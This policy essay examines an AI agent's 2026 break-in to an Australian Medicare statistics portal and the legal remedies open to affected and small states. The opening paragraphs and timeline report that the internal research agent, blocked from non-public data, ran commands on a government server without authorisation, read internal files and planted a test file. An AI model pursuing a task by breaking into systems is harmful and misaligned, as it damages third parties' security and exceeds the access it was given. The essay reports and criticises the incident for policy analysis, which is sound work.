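Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what an AI agent inside OpenAI did early on 19 June, Australian time. The agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the site's server without a password. It read some of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file there.

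The direct harm was slight. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the agent's persistence alarmed ministers. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent had met blocks, found a way around them and "didn't accept no for an answer".

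| 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
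| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |

New Australian laws give companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion into their own systems. OpenAI took at least 29 days to disclose what its agent had done to someone else's systems, counting from when it recorded the incident. The delay may not have broken any rule. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and that they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

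Australia has received an apology but no other remedy. It is unclear whether the breach broke Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans a bill in 2027 that would create a regulator and make prompt reporting compulsory. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

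### When a state answers for a private developer

Nobody disputes that OpenAI created the danger in this case, because the company admitted it. Australia had not noticed the intrusion and might never have known whom to accuse without that admission.

Holding the United States responsible is harder. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for a company's act if the company was exercising governmental authority or acting on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. None of these conditions applies to a private company's agent doing research on medical spending.

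A state can also be responsible for failing to supervise a company. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, accepts that an AI agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state. But it says international law "arguably" requires states to take care over the agents that companies develop and deploy on their territory. This duty would cover harm to people and businesses abroad as well as to governments, whether the agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it.

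The word "arguably" is needed because the ICJ has developed the duty of due diligence mainly in environmental cases, and governments disagree about whether it extends to computers. At the UN they have agreed to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. Britain argued in 2021 that making the norm voluntary showed that no specific customary rule yet existed. However, an ICJ judgment from 1949 supports extending the duty. The court held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors whose ships struck mines in Albanian waters. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known they were there and had warned nobody.

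Australia would probably lose a case against the United States over the June breach. There is no sign that American officials knew of it in time to give a warning. The duty to prevent transboundary harm also covers only significant harm, and Albanese himself called the direct implications "minor". Australia would have a stronger case over a similar breach in 2028. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their agents got into outside systems, so the American government can no longer call such incidents unforeseeable. If it still lets companies decide whether to tell the victims, it will struggle to show that it took due care.

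The first condition of the argument from imposed risk, taken as a moral complaint, holds fairly well for AI. A handful of companies build the most capable models and two governments have the power to regulate them, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases. The best objection is that people other than the developers will cause much of the harm. If a gang in one country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to rob a bank in Samoa, the developer, the gang and two governments share the blame. The complaint is clearest when a developer's own system does the damage, as in Australia.

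### Whether small states are more exposed

The gravest danger people see in AI is that it could escape human control and kill everyone. That danger threatens Germany as much as Tuvalu, so it gives Tuvalu no greater right to complain. Supporters of the nuclear ban had a similar difficulty, since a famine after a nuclear war could reach any country. Pacific islanders had special standing in that campaign because of past nuclear tests in their region, but no island has yet suffered an AI disaster.

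Small states can reply that weak defences make them more exposed. The World Development Report counts 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, which seems to support this. The World Bank counts roughly 85 high-income economies and 25 low-income ones, so there are about six teams for each high-income country and one for every four low-income countries.

But these figures are about poverty, and many small islands are not poor. Barbados, the Bahamas and Palau are all classed as high-income, and Guinea-Bissau is one of very few low-income members of AOSIS. Chad or Malawi could cite the comparison with more justification than Barbados, which hosted the Bridgetown summit. The gap in numbers also overstates the gap in protection, because rich countries have more to defend, including more banks and large companies that run their own teams.

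Small size is a separate weakness, because a small government may keep most of its services on one network that only a few people look after. In November 2022 criminals knocked out the Vanuatu government's network for several weeks without needing AI, and officials went back to pen and paper. An AI agent that is faster and more persistent than those criminals could do the same by accident.

The Medicare case suggests that the difference lies mainly in noticing an attack and recovering from it. Marles called Australia's cybersecurity agencies among the best in the world, and the agent got in anyway. But Services Australia had staff to check the inbox, test the flaw and close it. In a ministry with one technician, OpenAI's email could have gone unread for months. Attackers' growing speed adds to the disadvantage. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take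 about two and a half years to exploit a newly found flaw and now take about 10 hours, Head Topics reports, though such averages depend heavily on which flaws are counted. The intelligence partners of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warn more cautiously, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

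The law of many countries rejects the kind of excuse a developer could offer here, that it did not create these weak defences and that a country should repair them. Someone who carelessly knocks down a person with brittle bones must pay for the whole injury, even if most people would only have been bruised. Weak defences give a small state a reason to expect worse damage from the same incident, but no special claim about dangers that no country could survive.

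### Consent and benefit

The greatest difference between AI and nuclear testing is that most governments that worry about AI also want more of it, whereas fallout was of no use to the people of Rongelap. Australia hopes to host data centres, and on the day Albanese announced his regulator, he said he wanted the country to "reap the potential benefits from AI". A developer can reasonably ask how a country can complain about an industry whose products it is trying to attract.

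One answer is that a customer agrees only to the risks of what it buys. A Barbadian hospital that licenses a model to read scans accepts that the model may misread some, but not that another agent, in a laboratory abroad, may break into its records. Australia had never bought or approved the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and OpenAI was running it for its own purposes.

The developer can argue that Australians may benefit even from the risky exercises, because companies make models useful by running agents through vast numbers of exercises, and Australians enjoy the resulting products. Hansson's rule leaves room for this argument, because the more broadly one defines the system of risks, the easier it is to find some advantage in it. But Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, and poor countries have a good case that it is not. Their people benefit less from AI than Californians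 do, since they have less computing power and the models handle their languages worse, yet an agent can reach their computers just as easily.

A government that has bought an AI product has a weaker complaint about that product, but it can still object to systems it never chose. To preserve the stronger complaint, it should say clearly which one it is making. The hosts at Bridgetown put both complaints on the same agenda.

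### Forecasts and documented harm

The Marshallese could point to burns, and island states in the climate talks could point to tide-gauge records of rising seas. The well-documented harms from AI are mostly small, and the enormous ones are forecasts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But these are opinions, and a government that doubts them can find experts who share its doubts. The paper acknowledges that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability of such a catastrophe.

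Climate diplomats could rely on the IPCC, founded in 1988. Its authors assess thousands of studies, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The process is slow and tends to produce cautious wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it in court. The ICJ's judges emphasised the panel's role near the start of their 2025 opinion (IISD, *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025*, 2025).

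The UN's scientific panel on AI has had members only since February 2026. Its task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Governments do not approve its findings line by line, so it can work faster than the IPCC, but they can also disown those findings. Companies hold much of the evidence on AI. Only OpenAI could have searched the billions of runs in which it found the Medicare incident. After Castle Bravo, the American government similarly held the measurements that showed how far the fallout had spread.

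A small state could still build a respectable case from incidents. New Zealand won interim measures in 1973 without proving that French fallout had made anybody ill. The Medicare breach is good evidence that an agent can defeat security controls while pursuing a harmless task and that its developer may take weeks to notice, but it is weak evidence that AI will escape control altogether. Governments that want to argue from facts should probably begin by demanding incident reports and independent tests, which would produce the evidence needed to support any larger demand.

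### Who can reduce the danger

The last condition is that only those who create the danger can remedy it. No islander could have stopped fallout from landing on Rongelap, but anyone who runs a website can repair it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia called the matter a "security vulnerability", which put the emphasis on Australia's server. The Australian reviewers partly accepted this and recommended that agencies disconnect systems that don't need to be online.

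Donors can also pay for better defences. In 2023 Australia set aside more than A$26 million for cyber assistance teams in the Pacific and another A$17 million to find and fix cyber weaknesses there, according to AAP's *Nearly $600m to strengthen cyber defences in new plan*. Such help is welcome, and it costs a developer's home country much less than limiting its companies would.

But a victim has to close every hole in every system, while a developer can test an agent before letting it onto the open internet. Only the developer can read the agent's records afterwards. So for accidents of the Australian kind, the main remedy lies with the company and the government that regulates it. For attacks by criminals, the remedy is more evenly shared, and once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do little about how they use it.

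### Scholarship on a duty to regulate AI

Legal scholars who want states to restrain AI developers rely on different rules. The Partnership on AI argues from the duty of care between states. Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm might be irreversible. They combine it with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them, and conclude that every state must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

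Their argument suits a danger that nobody can yet measure, but it has two weaknesses. First, they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact scope, and some governments deny that it is a general rule. Second, a state owes human-rights duties mainly to people under its jurisdiction, so an islander might have trouble invoking them against the United States. The ICJ's climate opinion, published a few months after their article, helps with the first weakness because the judges included precautionary measures in the duty to prevent environmental harm.

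The narrower argument is more useful to a small state because it applies to incidents that have already happened. If an AI agent has damaged a country's systems, the argument gives that country a complaint of its own, whereas a duty to prevent extinction is owed to everyone equally.

### A hypothetical question for the Court

The law is unsettled, so a small state could try to have the ICJ clarify it, as Vanuatu did on climate change. The UN General Assembly requested the climate opinion under Article 96 of the UN Charter. The following text is hypothetical, and no government has proposed it.

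> *Hypothetical request for an advisory opinion*
>
> 1. What are the obligations of States under international law to prevent significant harm to other States, and to people in them, from advanced artificial intelligence systems that public or private actors within their jurisdiction develop or use for non-military purposes, throughout the life cycle of those systems?
> 2. What are the legal consequences for States that breach these obligations, with respect to States that suffer such harm, particularly those with limited means to detect it and recover from it?

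Like Vanuatu's question, this one names no country and is not about whether anyone has broken the law. The phrase "life cycle" would bring in systems that a company is still training, such as the Medicare agent. Governments accepted this idea for military AI in December 2024, when the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of its life cycle, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Excluding military systems would omit an important subject but might spare the question's sponsors opposition from every country with a large army. "Limited means" would cover Malawi as well as Tuvalu, which should widen support.

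The sponsors should plan for a two-thirds majority, in case the Assembly treats the request as an important question. Abstentions do not count, so opponents would need votes against it. If the 117 states that approved the AI panel's members all supported the request, it would take 59 votes against to deny it two-thirds. If only 80 supported it, 41 would be enough. The United States did not block the climate request in 2023, but it is unlikely to do the same again after voting against the AI panel. China is harder to predict because it favours a central role for the UN, but its own companies would come under the same duty.

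Governments that simply dislike the idea would probably call it political, abstract or premature. Those objections seldom succeed at the International Court of Justice, which answered an abstract question about nuclear weapons in 1996 and has never used its discretion to refuse a request from the General Assembly. Other governments would complain that a court case might disrupt the talks on a safety framework, as many said of the climate talks when Palau proposed its climate question in 2011.

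The more serious legal objection is that the judges would have very little law to apply. They drew much of their climate opinion from three treaties with nearly universal membership. The only binding international treaty devoted to AI is a Council of Europe convention of 2024, whose drafters deliberately kept its principles very general. The judges would have to extend a mostly environmental duty to software, without a body like the IPCC to settle the facts, and they might decline. An opinion that found no such duty would leave small states worse off than the present uncertainty does, much as the Marshallese lawsuits left a stricter test for the next claimant.

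The most damaging political objection may come from developing countries. A duty to supervise AI would also bind India, Kenya and Brazil as their AI industries grew, and some governments would fear that cautious developers might stop selling to them. The sponsors could answer that due diligence requires less of a country with fewer means. They would probably also have to add a paragraph about access to AI, as Algeria tried to add one about finance to the climate resolution.

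### Seven years and the pace of AI

The law students in Port Vila chose their goal in March 2019, and the Assembly voted to welcome the ICJ's opinion in May 2026. A campaign on AI that began in January 2027 and moved at the same speed would reach that stage in March 2034. AI changed a great deal during the students' campaign. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model known for writing a few paragraphs of plausible prose, the month before they chose their goal. About a month after the Assembly voted, the company could have discovered, if it had been looking, that an AI agent could break into a foreign government's server without being asked to.

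Part of that time is avoidable. The Court itself has worked at very different speeds.

| Question | Assembly's request | Opinion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | December 1994 | July 1996 | 19 |
| Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory | December 2003 | July 2004 | 7 |
| Chagos Islands | June 2017 | February 2019 | 20 |
| Climate change | March 2023 | July 2025 | 28 |

Vanuatu's request for a climate opinion took 18 months to get from announcement to a vote in the UN General Assembly, and the International Court of Justice took another 28 months to answer it. At that pace, an AI request announced in January 2027 would produce an opinion in November 2030. If the sponsors won a vote by December 2027 and the court moved as fast as it did on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, which took seven months, they could have an opinion in July 2028. This is optimistic,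 because the wall case concerned one structure and dozens of governments would want to argue about AI.

A slow opinion could still be worth having. The judges would describe a standard of care that becomes stricter as the danger grows, so their answer need not go out of date as the models change. Governments would also have to put their positions in writing long before any ruling. But a country that fears what AI companies may do in the next two years cannot rely on the Court for protection. If it has only a few diplomats, it should probably use them elsewhere first.

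### Larger markets and conditions on access

Australia has chosen a faster route. Its planned standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations under consideration:

- security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identification and management of serious risks
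- rapid notice of incidents to the Australian government
- independent evaluation of models
- published safety and security frameworks
- adaptation to new standards as the technology changes.

This kind of condition on market entry can cover more than a purchasing contract. Mia Mottley's off switch would let Barbados stop using a product, but the Medicare agent was not a product, so Australia had nothing to switch off. A country that controls entry to its market can make rules about what companies do in their own laboratories.

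Australia also has some leverage over the developers because they want to build data centres there. OpenAI and its partner are waiting for approval of a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic needs state and federal consent for a 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Johanna Weaver, formerly Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the UN, thinks the country is well placed to lead others in a campaign for safeguards. She also asks how the United States would respond, since Australian rules on social media have already angered the Trump administration.

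Small states could gain a good deal by joining such an effort if they asked for something specific. Under the Australian plan, a company whose agent had broken into a ministry in Samoa would notify Australia, but nobody would have to tell Samoa. Pacific governments could ask Australia to require companies to notify any country whose systems an agent had entered, and to pass on any warnings Australia received. Australia would give up little by agreeing. Larger partners would still decide how strict the rules were, and they might give them up to secure a data centre.

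### Liability

Liability would also let small states act without a vote at the United Nations, but they would mostly have to rely on American courts. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the developer is the most obvious target for a civil claim, and that a victim might also sue whoever deployed the AI agent. The main difficulty with American anti-hacking law is that a claimant has to show intent, and no court has yet decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without a person telling it to.

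Another problem is that Australia could claim little beyond the cost of its investigation in the Medicare case. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines would trouble companies this rich and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Prosecutors would then face the problem of intent again, which is why Australia is interested in an offence of failing to prevent harm.

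The treaties on civil nuclear accidents offer a model for AI. They require a plant's operator to carry insurance and to pay for damage up to a fixed limit, whoever was to blame. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on cross-border AI harm, cites work that treats this system as a precedent. AOSIS borrowed from the same body of law for its insurance pool in 1991. Under a similar system for AI, insurers would have a reason to inspect developers, and victims would not have to prove what an agent "intended". But a developer's home government would have to impose the insurance. Nuclear states agreed partly because the limit on payments protected their own industry, and the United States might demand a similar limit before agreeing. Payments also would not help after an irreparable catastrophe.

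### A treaty without the United States and China

Non-developer states could also write a treaty among themselves, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. The nuclear ban has not removed any warheads, but an AI treaty would have an advantage because AI companies need buyers, data centres and equipment abroad, while nuclear-armed governments do not need foreign customers for their weapons. For example, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips is based in the Netherlands, which signed the Norwegian-Finnish call.

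Members of a treaty could agree to admit only models that had passed independent tests, to share incident reports and to help one another after an attack. If the EU, Canada and Australia joined, developers would have a strong commercial reason to comply. If the members were mostly small islands, developers could ignore the treaty or leave those markets, and the islands would lose the technology without becoming safer from agents abroad. The treaty therefore depends on larger markets as much as Australia's approach does. It would take longer to negotiate than a set of matching national laws, though a government could not drop it as easily after an election.

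### Borrowed credibility

A campaign for AI limits led by small states would be suspected of speaking for organisations in rich countries. Most of the organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk, and most of their money, are in those countries, especially the United States and Britain. They would gain a great deal if a Pacific prime minister made their case. Developing countries have complained before, at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, that some Northern campaign groups had more say than many small states.

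The charge would be fair against a campaign that presented Vanuatu's government with a finished text. A government that moved its few diplomats from work on climate change to work on a pause in AI training would owe its voters an explanation.

A campaign can receive outside help and still be a country's own. Most of Vanuatu's foreign help on climate change arrived after local students and their government had chosen the goal. To judge whose campaign it is, one can ask who chose the demand, whether the government could drop it without losing other support, and what would remain in the country afterwards. A proposal for incident notices and a regional response team would meet these tests more easily than a proposal for a pause, because islanders would get something from it even if the great powers refused everything else.

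### Aid and the risk of silence

The other objection is that small states could not keep up such a campaign because they depend on the governments they would be criticising. Plenty of evidence supports this. Palau dropped its climate question while it waited for American money, and in 2025 several governments stopped supporting a charge on shipping emissions after American threats. On AI, companies could also apply pressure if a ministry relied on their software or a training centre relied on their donations.

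Some dependent states still speak out. The Marshall Islands sued the United States in 2014 while relying on it for defence and much of its budget, and the United States did not openly retaliate. Countries also depend on different patrons. Vanuatu and Barbados have no defence compact with Washington, so they could take the lead while Palau and the Marshall Islands gave quieter support or abstained. If the core group were large, the United States would have to threaten many governments at once.

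The Pacific islands have an advantage on AI that they lacked on nuclear tests and shipping. Australia, their largest donor, would have little reason to punish them for asking that developers report break-ins by their AI agents, because it has its own grievance against an American developer and already pays for cyber defences in the region. It might be less patient if the islands asked for limits that threatened its data centres.
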